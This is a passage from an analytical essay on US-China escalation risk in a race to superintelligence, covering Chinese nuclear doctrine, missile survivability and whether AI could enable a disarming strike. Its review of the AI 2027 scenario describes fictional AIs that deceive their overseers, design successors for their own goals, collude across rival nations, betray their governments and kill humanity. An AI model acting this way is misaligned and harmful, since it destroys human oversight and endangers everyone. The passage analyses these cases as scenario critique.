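Like Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference, such promises might not outlast the leaders who made them. Patell and Guest add that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from breaking it.

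The United States could more easily dissuade China from attacking if Chinese leaders doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was close to one, or that it would use one to destroy them. It would then need only to reassure them enough that war seemed the worse option, and only until they caught up or found other sources of strength. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

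Katzke and Futerman would object that no realistic promise can change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. They are probably right if China is sure it is about to lose its deterrent, but less likely to be right if it has doubts. An evident intelligence explosion would remove many of those doubts, so the United States would have to give up the means of disarming China before the explosion began. Advocates of racing who want the United States to be able to disarm China, as Aschenbrenner does, could not make this reply.

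## How the AI 2027 scenario handles escalation between the United States and China

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure China before an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fictional account of such an explosion, the United States hardly tries to. The scenario gives a month-by-month account of a race to superintelligence between an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who turned the team's forecasts into a story. The team offers it as a prediction, not as advice, and based it partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials decides whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. The two countries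 avoid nuclear war in both endings, but human diplomacy plays only a small part in this.

### Tianwan, the theft and the first cyberattacks

In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, the General Secretary, nationalises AI research and starts moving it to a guarded zone at Tianwan, the largest nuclear power plant in the world. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there, and by August 2027 Tianwan holds 60 percent of the country's AI computing power.

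Concentrating the Chinese project at one site makes it harder to hack but easier to bomb. One successful raid could destroy most of it, whereas OpenBrain has data centres all over the United States, and other American companies together own two and a half times as much computing power as OpenBrain. But an American president would have to bomb a site next to nuclear reactors.

In AI 2027, some Chinese Communist Party members want to blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. The General Secretary decides to steal OpenBrain's model weights instead. A blockade would not affect chips that were already installed, so it would have to begin long before AI became decisive, while the evidence that it would be decisive was still weak.

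In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They use an insider's credentials to copy it from about 25 servers, roughly 4 percent from each, in under two hours. OpenBrain notices the theft, and the US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut Tianwan off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

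A president more willing to take risks could have bombed Tianwan at this point, before DeepCent had the stolen model running efficiently. But AI is only the administration's second priority, and few allies would support a war over a stolen model. The theft probably makes a Chinese attack less likely for some months, because Beijing has found a way to keep up without attacking. It can't easily steal another model, since OpenBrain then tightens its security.

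### What the two governments consider in August 2027

By August, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster. American defence officials start to ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They don't work out how this would happen. AI 2027 comes closest to describing a mechanism in a footnote to one of its endings, which imagines a few thousand undersea drones that follow enemy submarines and attack them all at once. The officials are therefore frightened well before anyone has built a weapon that could disarm China, as one would expect from Mueller's emphasis on beliefs.

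The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort if China threatens America's lead. This would be a preventive attack by the leading state, the kind that Burdette and Demelash thought relatively more likely. American diplomats also sketch an arms control treaty, but their government would rather extend its lead, and China's overtures produce no agreement.

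By then, DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain's research is moving at 25 times the ordinary pace, so it does in two months what would once have taken about four years. DeepCent's is moving at only 10 times the ordinary pace, so the gap is likely to grow. Chinese doves suggest another theft, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. The hawks want to act against Taiwan, but it is probably too late for that to work, because the timetable in the web version of *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in December if the race continues, and OpenBrain could probably build it with the chips it already has. A Chinese leader willing to gamble would instead have to attack the data centres directly, and would have to hit many of them.

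In AI 2027, China's General Secretary is unusually well informed about the American project until August, when the White House catches the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain. China has had spies there for years, and this one has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Catching the spy improves American security, but it leaves Beijing guessing when it has most reason to be afraid. In October, a whistleblower tells the New York Times that Agent-4 may be out of control, and China learns this most alarming fact about the project from the newspaper's report. Without the leak, the General Secretary might have stayed calm for longer, or he might have assumed something worse.

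### The race ending

In this ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government easily, and Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

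The most dangerous moment in the race ending seems to come when the General Secretary has offered nearly everything he can, without success. He still has working nuclear missiles, but perhaps only a month before the United States has superintelligence. He could put his nuclear forces on alert and repeat the offer as a demand, or he could attack American data centres. AI 2027 has him do neither and doesn't explain why. The story moves on to a cheerful American holiday season, and China returns in 2028 with a mildly superhuman AI of its own.

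In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces American commanders during 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. China's AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. The American military overcomes its reluctance to take humans out of the loop, and both countries build vast numbers of drones, missiles and interceptors. Real governments in this position would be close to the "use it or lose it" problem. The governments in the scenario avoid it because neither side's AI wants to fight the other.

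In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose that their countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would supposedly be for both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. Consensus-1 actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Although the scenario includes no nuclear war, its outcome is hardly a success for deterrence.

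### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes 6–4 the other way, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, builds safer but less capable models, and loses its lead. By December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but the President has merged the main American projects, so OpenBrain has half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent. China fears it will soon fall hopelessly behind. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that.

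Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government trusts these methods enough or wants to seem to give in, so they agree on nothing. The two sides keep hacking each other. American attacks, together with the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February, while OpenBrain loses less. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the paper on mutual assured AI malfunction here, but in their story sabotage mostly holds back the weaker side, so it does little to restrain the United States.

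In February 2028 OpenBrain's latest model, Safer-3, gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake him, race until he can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war and that China is already making vague threats. He chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight and that if it does, the two countries can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. A slightly more cautious president would have tried for the deal first. China might have attacked during those months if its leader had been slightly less cautious, since OpenBrain was pulling ahead again and talks had failed.

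In July, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray its government and reaches a deal with its American counterpart, Safer-4. They agree to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to the United States. DeepCent-2 will also let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. China's leaders see only a decoy peace treaty that seems to give both countries almost everything they want.

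An AI called Consensus-1 enforces this treaty too. The two countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which follows the treaty over any later order. If one country breaks the treaty halfway through, it has to fight both the other country and the part of its own infrastructure that it has already converted.

This is a clever answer to the commitment problem, but it binds the weaker side sooner. Suppose computing power stands for military power, and the United States still has 50 percent of the world's total to China's 10. If the United States defects after converting a fraction *f* of its chips, it has 50(1 − *f*) on its side and 50*f* + 10 against it, the converted chips plus China's. These are equal when *f* is 0.4, so until the United States has converted 40 percent of its chips, it could break the treaty and expect to win, whereas China never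 could. Converting the most important chips first, as *AI 2027* suggests, would shorten this period. China also loses little by starting, since without a treaty it would face all of the United States' computing power.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China's mistake is to trust its own AI. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out, Chinese AI systems sabotage the attempt to suppress them, and a bloodless coup ends Communist rule. A world government under obvious American control follows. The General Secretary in the race ending feared this outcome, and here it comes about because of the treaty that was supposed to keep the peace. AI 2027 says little about what the people in charge of China's nuclear missiles do during these events.

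### Why Beijing never strikes

The AI 2027 summary predicts that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The slowdown ending is formally a deal, but it amounts to a surrender by the Chinese Communist Party, which doesn't know it has surrendered. Neither ending includes war, partly because of several of the scenario's assumptions.

In AI 2027, the small American lead gives China a reason not to attack. DeepCent is never more than a few months behind in 2027, largely because China stole Agent-2, so Beijing can hope to catch up. China also has a lot to lose, because the United States could respond to an attack by destroying the datacenters at Tianwan. If the theft had failed and China had been six months behind or more when the intelligence explosion began, it would have had less to lose from retaliation and more reason to fear the American lead.

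AI 2027 also pairs a bold American president with a cautious Chinese leader. The President turns down a pause in one ending and accepts a risk of nuclear war in the other, while the General Secretary keeps asking for talks. Two cautious leaders might well have agreed on a pause in 2027, and two bold ones might have gone to war. It is reasonable for a scenario to choose one pairing, but both endings use the same one, so the absence of nuclear war in them is weak evidence that a real race would avoid it.

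In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments fail to agree in August 2027, again in November or December, and, in the slowdown ending, at a summit in June 2028. Only the AIs can make a deal that both sides accept. Peace depends on China staying patient until they do, which takes about a year in the slowdown ending and longer in the race ending.

### Criticism and the authors' later work

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* calls the leaders' attitude to nuclear risk "extremely unrealistic". It argues that great powers want to keep competition away from nuclear brinkmanship and would be frightened by the thought of undermining deterrence. It says nobody would be "jubilant", as the scenario's American committee is when Agent-5 promises victory over China.

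This is a good objection, but it applies better to the slowdown ending than to the race ending. In the race ending, the committee gets much of its evidence from Agent-5, which wants the race to continue and is far better at office politics than any human. Before that, the committee's members were properly frightened, and the mood in government was as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 honestly tells the President that racing could lead to nuclear war. He races anyway, so deceptive advice can't explain his decision. The real evidence is mixed, since President Trump's opposition to a slowdown is consistent with the fictional President's behavior, but his administration's hotline with China is not.

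Inference Magazine also doubts that AI would give either country a decisive advantage, though it concedes that the perception of one might start an arms race. Its main technical objection is that AI research depends more on computing power for experiments than on the number of researchers. AI 2027 expects a superhuman coder to make research about five times faster, while Inference Magazine expects it to be between 20 percent faster and three times faster. If Inference Magazine is right, a two-month lead matters much less, and Beijing has much less reason to fight over it.

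Alexander discusses the danger more directly on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, than the story does. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he applies the logic of preventive attack to a three-month American lead, which might force China to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. He thinks this might also create an opportunity for a deal, and leaves readers to decide how likely that is. In the race ending, the General Secretary reaches the same choice, but the story then moves on to another subject.

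A war over Taiwan could also come first, for reasons unrelated to AI. AI 2027 partly acknowledges this when it mentions that China was preparing to invade anyway. Xi Jinping reportedly wants his forces to be able to win such a war by 2027, though that does not mean he plans to start one. A war that stopped Taiwanese chip production would shrink America's advantage in computing power. In the slowdown ending, the United States can pause to fix its AI only because it has that advantage, so after such a war neither country might feel able to pause. The war might also disrupt trade and power supplies enough to delay AI in both countries. But because the two militaries would already be fighting, a raid on a data centre would be a much smaller escalation.

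The authors have since lengthened their timelines. According to notes added to *AI 2027* during 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were later. One author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder that sets off the intelligence explosion. In July 2025 the team updated its forecast, which made the median a year and a half later. Slower progress toward AGI would give the two governments more time to negotiate, but also a longer period in which they could fight over Taiwan.

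*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also changes the politics by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it. China is more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. The American government would then have to restrain three companies to slow down, and China would have to attack all three to stop the United States by force.

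The group's other sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what its authors think should happen. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The two governments make this deal before superintelligence exists, which they fail to do in either ending of *AI 2027*. Because *Plan A* is a recommendation, it doesn't show that the two governments would make such a deal.

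## Chinese writing on AI and the survival of China's nuclear forces

The General Secretary in *AI 2027* fears that an American superintelligence will overthrow his government. Chinese nuclear strategists have worried for much longer about whether enough of their missiles would survive an American attack to retaliate. AI is the latest American advantage that might prevent China from retaliating, after accurate conventional missiles and missile defence. This fear does not require a belief in superintelligence, so it could contribute to a nuclear crisis even if Beijing thinks the race to AGI is an American fantasy.

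Wu Riqiang, who studies nuclear strategy at Renmin University of China, wrote in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (Wu, 2013) that Chinese scholars generally ask whether China's nuclear weapons could survive an attack, while most Westerners ask whether China's new weapons make a crisis more likely to escalate. A missile that is harder to find may therefore look stabilising in Beijing but threatening in Washington.

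### How small a deterrent China has accepted

Many strategists think a state can deter a nuclear attack only if it is certain it could retaliate. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) examines whether China met that standard. It uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. It finds that China's ability to retaliate has always been "far from assured", and concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

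Models of this kind usually start with the victim's missiles, take away those that the attacker destroys, and then take away those that malfunction or that missile defences stop. Suppose that China has 20 missiles able to reach the United States, and that each has a 10 percent chance of surviving the attack and hitting its target. (These figures are invented and are not Wu's.) If *a* is that chance, *n* is the number of missiles, and the missiles' fates are independent, the chance that none arrives is

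(1 − a)ⁿ

which here is about 12 percent. On average only two missiles would arrive, which is a feeble force by Western standards. But an American president considering the attack would face an 88 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion in the United States, and that might well be enough to deter him.

Wu calls this "first-strike uncertainty", which he explains in *Certainty of Uncertainty* as keeping the other side from being confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed. But the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter an attack. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union still threatened it with nuclear attack. The superpowers began to believe that China could retaliate at all only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed its DF-3 intermediate-range missiles. China's own leaders became confident of this roughly a decade later, when their missile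 forces could launch independently. Yet by Wu's model, retaliation against the Soviet Union was still far from assured in 1984, so China's leaders seem to have felt safe with a deterrent that might well have failed.

In a talk at an American laboratory, Wu (2019) traced this to a Chinese nuclear philosophy that emphasises the nuclear taboo, the widespread revulsion against using nuclear weapons. If an enemy is already reluctant to use them, a small risk of retaliation may be enough to deter it. Wu added that China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. Storing warheads apart from missiles, for example, makes an unauthorised launch harder but makes it easier for an enemy to destroy the force before China can use it.

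This history could make China's leaders either less or more likely to panic in a race to AGI. After decades with a weak deterrent, they may not panic over the first report of a better American sensor. But they can also lose fewer warheads before they have none left. A country that expects 200 warheads to get through can lose nine-tenths of them and still destroy 20 cities. The same proportional loss would probably leave a country that expects two to get through with none.

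Wu's model stops at 2010, and China has enlarged its arsenal considerably since. In his 2019 talk, he thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. That is reassuring if both countries keep improving their weapons at roughly similar speeds, but much less so if only the United States has an intelligence explosion, because the threat would then grow far faster than China's capacity to respond.

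### What AI could do to the odds

AI could help an attacker locate mobile missiles and submarines, stop the missiles that survive its strike, and prevent Chinese leaders from ordering a launch. These effects multiply together. The table uses the same hypothetical force of 20 missiles.

| Case | Missiles | Chance each gets through | Average number arriving | Chance none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
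| Starting point | 20 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| New defences stop half the survivors | 20 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| Better tracking also cuts survival to a fifth | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| China builds more missiles | 210 | 1% | 2.1 | 12% |

Missile defence that stops half the missiles reaching it would be nearly useless against Russia's arsenal, but it would triple the chance that this small Chinese force fails completely. This may be why Wu singles out American missile defence as a potentially destabilising factor. If tracking also improved, China would need about ten times as many missiles to bring its chance of complete failure back to the original level.

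The calculation overstates how well either government could predict the result, because it treats each missile's fate as independent. An algorithm that learns to recognise one Chinese launcher may recognise all of them, or the same decoy may fool it every time. Real results would therefore be closer to all or nothing.

Chinese experts discussed these fears at a September 2018 workshop in Beijing held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Thirteen experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States contributed to the resulting book, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019). Its editor, Lora Saalman, writes that China may be basing decisions on the fear of an AI-enabled American "decapitation" strike, a first strike that would destroy its command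 system so that nobody could order retaliation. The attack might not be nuclear. She thinks Chinese planners are worried about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to build precise non-nuclear weapons that can hit distant targets quickly.

She infers the worry partly from China's interest in swarms of unmanned craft at sea, in the air and in space, which could watch for an attack and perhaps fight it off. Such swarms would also be useful in a war over Taiwan, so China's interest in them is weak evidence of nuclear fears. The subject also comes up in Chinese writing on deterrence, including Wu's, and that is stronger evidence. A seminar announcement for Wu's *Merits of Uncertainty* relates his model to American advances in missile defence and counterforce (attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons).

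Saalman also found that the mere possibility that AI could make a second strike obsolete had already helped push states towards quicker retaliation and more offensive postures, even where official doctrine had not changed. One chapter of the book, on how AI might affect strategic stability, treats "psychological anxiety" as a separate category. This fits Geist and Lohn's argument that a tracking system can do harm merely by appearing to work. Fearon doubts that such systems would ever defeat determined countermeasures, but that would reassure Beijing only if Chinese planners agreed with him.

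American policy has given the planners reasons for suspicion. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should keep and improve its ability to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war, mainly by destroying Chinese weapons first. They report that Chinese experts distrusted Washington's refusal to say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability, in which each country can devastate the other. The experts said that if the United States could not answer such a simple question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship". An American AI programme that openly aimed for dominance would make that suspicion worse.

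### Hide, build more or fire sooner

*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) describes the choices that new American capabilities might force on China. China could expand its forces and keep its strategy of retaliating only after an attack, adopt launch on warning (firing when its sensors report incoming missiles), or prepare to fight a limited nuclear war. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) similarly warns that nuclear-armed states in general may diversify their forces or adopt launch on warning to protect their deterrents against AI.

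Building more missiles is slow, expensive and alarming to the other side, but it gives leaders time to think in a crisis. Launch on warning is cheaper but more dangerous, and because forces have to be ready to fire within minutes, it could also undermine the political control that Wu says China has valued most.

According to Saalman, AI appeals strongly to countries with poor early warning. Some East Asian experts hoped that machines would judge an alarm faster and more objectively than frightened officers. A better system would help, but rare events are hard to detect reliably. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a system detects every attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years, about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, about 91 percent will still be false. An attack is more likely during a crisis, which changes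 these odds, but an officer would then also be more inclined to believe a false alarm.

China could also put weapons on unmanned submarines, aircraft or spaceplanes that stay out for long periods. Saalman expects these to become the preferred AI-enabled platforms for delivering nuclear weapons because they are hard to find and destroy. But she notes that some states in the region have not made clear which of their drones are for combat, and that it would be hard to tell an accidental collision from a deliberate one. It may also be unclear which vehicles carry nuclear weapons, as with China's DF-ZF hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed. An American commander might therefore destroy part of China's deterrent while thinking he was sinking a surveillance drone.

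China could adopt any of these remedies without trying to stop American AI research. Mutual assured AI malfunction, by contrast, requires Beijing to conclude that the American project itself is intolerable. A frightened China might instead build more missiles and adopt faster launch procedures, and the main danger would then be an accident or a misjudged crisis.

### Whether Beijing believes in a decisive lead

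The English-language debate contains little evidence about Chinese views of AGI or superintelligence as a threat to the state, and most of it is second-hand. Rendall and colleagues, for example, rely largely on foreign analysts and journalists to argue that China is not evidently racing. Chinese strategists may have written more than has been translated, so this evidence is a weak basis for saying that they don't care about the threat.

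The limited evidence suggests that Beijing sees AI as enormously important but does not think it is in a final sprint. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. In a footnote, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Most of the Chinese experts Mazarr described did not expect a decisive setback. Saalman reports that the prevailing view at the Beijing workshop was that a weaker state could use AI as an equaliser, though participants also feared a division into AI "haves" and "have-nots". The workshop took place in 2018, before large language models made AGI seem close.

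China's chip purchases are more recent evidence. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced it could buy with an American licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything in two years would probably buy whatever computing power it could get, while one that expected a contest lasting decades would be more willing to accept a delay for the sake of independence. Beijing may also fear that Washington could cut off the supply or tamper with the chips, so its restraint is not conclusive evidence of what it believes about AGI.

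China also seems to care about falling behind. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and two Chinese ministries objected when the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through foreign data centres. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

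All of this is compatible with Mueller's suggestion that China may be content to copy American AI and apply it widely. Copying would become harder if American laboratories secured their models and Washington also cut off China's access to rented computing power. Beijing might then grow more alarmed, even if its view of AGI had not changed, because copying no longer allowed it to keep up.

Diplomatic language is a poor guide to these beliefs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said after a September summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, after a later meeting, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going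 into a specific definition. Agreement on the term doesn't show that Xi expects machines far cleverer than people, or that he thinks the first country to build them will rule the rest.

### The dialogue that began in 2026

The official talks on AI are mostly about accidents and human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes little further cooperation until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving disputes over chips to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Stanciuc's (2026) *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* reports that Bessent left those disputes out when he proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September.

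Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held the first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At their summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to continue the talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

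The channel could prevent some dangerous mistakes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for a warning. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

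Bessent created the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who, like Bessent, is mainly responsible for economic policy. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Economic officials are well placed to arrange such comparisons, but probably not to discuss whether American sensors can find Chinese submarines.

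Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

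Even a firm rule could allow launch on warning. A leader with five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may have no way to check the recommendation. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A rule setting a minimum decision time would address this risk more directly, but China could accept it only if it was confident its missiles would survive the wait.

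The United States has kept competing. It tightened the rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi says he wants a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that he and Chinese commentators apply to trade and Taiwan as well as weapons. The definition in Saalman's book is narrower and requires each country to be confident that its adversaries cannot undermine its nuclear deterrent. The incident channel and the promise of human control do not give China that confidence, and neither commits the United States to accepting mutual vulnerability.

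## Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

China's leaders would have less to fear from American AI if no AI, however intelligent, could defeat a well-prepared nuclear force. An attacker that combined better tracking, missile defence and attacks on command systems would not need any of them to work perfectly.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but he did not work out an attack in detail. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* comes much closer to doing so. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do most programming and office work but may still fall short of superintelligence. The attacker, which could only be the United States or China, needs more accurate missiles, interceptors in space, and satellites that can find launchers and submarines. Engineers know roughly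 how to build all of these, but building enough of them would cost too much or take too long. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of the research and design and so cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude. His scenario is harder to dismiss than Aschenbrenner's idea of a billion mouse-sized drones because it requires no unknown science.

In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker strikes in peacetime, when most of the enemy's weapons are in known places. Silos don't move, bombers are at their airfields, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison. Only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons from orbit, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a reply. Hacking, a staged attack that seems to come from someone else, or an attack on the leaders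 themselves could delay them further.

A few weapons would probably survive an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, so the attacker would depend on missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, and the misses were independent, it would have only about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. Pimpale imagines a larger defence, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

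Even 100,000 space-based interceptors might stop only a small number of missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, because it cannot know where the launch will come from and has to spread them around the whole planet. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, and far fewer modern missiles that climb faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not a force that had mostly escaped.

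Surprise and missile defence are also hard to combine. A rival that saw 100,000 interceptors go into orbit would have good reason to send its launchers out of garrison and more submarines to sea. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something innocent, such as a data centre in space. This could hide the weapons' purpose but not their number, and one good spy could expose the disguise.

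The United States has had an advantage of this kind before. Pimpale writes that a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. He adds that the US Navy could by then track almost all Soviet missile submarines. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agrees that the navy was better at tracking submarines than people usually acknowledge, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

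### Fearon's case for survival

In his chapter for the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI is assumed to be able to do anything that physics allows, no defence will seem good enough. He therefore asks what even a very capable system would struggle to do.

A disarming strike is one of his main examples. The attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. This takes thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people, which nobody can rehearse against the real target. The attacker could run simulations, but those would rest on assumptions about a secretive enemy. AGI might produce better simulations, but nobody could be certain that they were better.

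The defender can cheaply add to the uncertainty by building decoys and by tossing a coin in private to choose routes and hiding places. Even if physics determines the result, a computer elsewhere could not predict the toss because it would lack the necessary measurements. The defender can also isolate its command networks and authenticate orders with random codes on paper. If it fears that hackers will take over its missiles in flight, it can program them before launch to need no further instructions, though Fearon admits that this would be dangerous.

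Even perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

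Several of these remedies are themselves frightening. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb near one of its ports would be unlikely to see it as stabilising. The remedies also take time, and the ability to smuggle bombs does not protect a state that has not yet done so.

Fearon makes a strong case that an attacker could not be confident of success, but a weaker one that the attack would fail, since an untested plan may work. He concludes flatly that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, but most of his argument supports the more cautious claim that high confidence in a disarming strike is unlikely. He makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, since it could get around an isolated network by taking over the officers who run it. He thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

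### Limits on any computer

In his book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study, makes the more ambitious argument that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is computationally intractable. Sensor fusion means combining signals from many sensors into one reliable picture, which an attacker has to do to find a nuclear force. Intractable means roughly that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no practical computer could finish it. Fearon writes in one footnote that Geist is certain AGI cannot do it, and in another that the task "may be" intractable even for quantum computers.

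A simple example (not Geist's) shows how the work can grow. Suppose ten identical trucks appear in each of three satellite images taken a few hours apart. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the trucks across the images. With 20 trucks, there are about 6 × 10³⁶.

A computer does not have to try every possible match, because it can rule out any that would require a truck to drive at 500 miles an hour. Good approximations also often solve problems whose exact solution is out of reach. Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, so they don't show that finding Chinese launchers is one of those cases. However, a defender who uses decoys is trying to make the case as hard as possible. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but is not sure he would take it as far as Geist does.

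Geist made a more plausible argument when he told KBIA (2023), an American public radio station, that nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer". If two identical trucks drive into a tunnel and two drive out, and no sensor recorded which one had the missile, better analysis of the photographs will not reveal it, and the attacker will need another sensor or a spy to find out.

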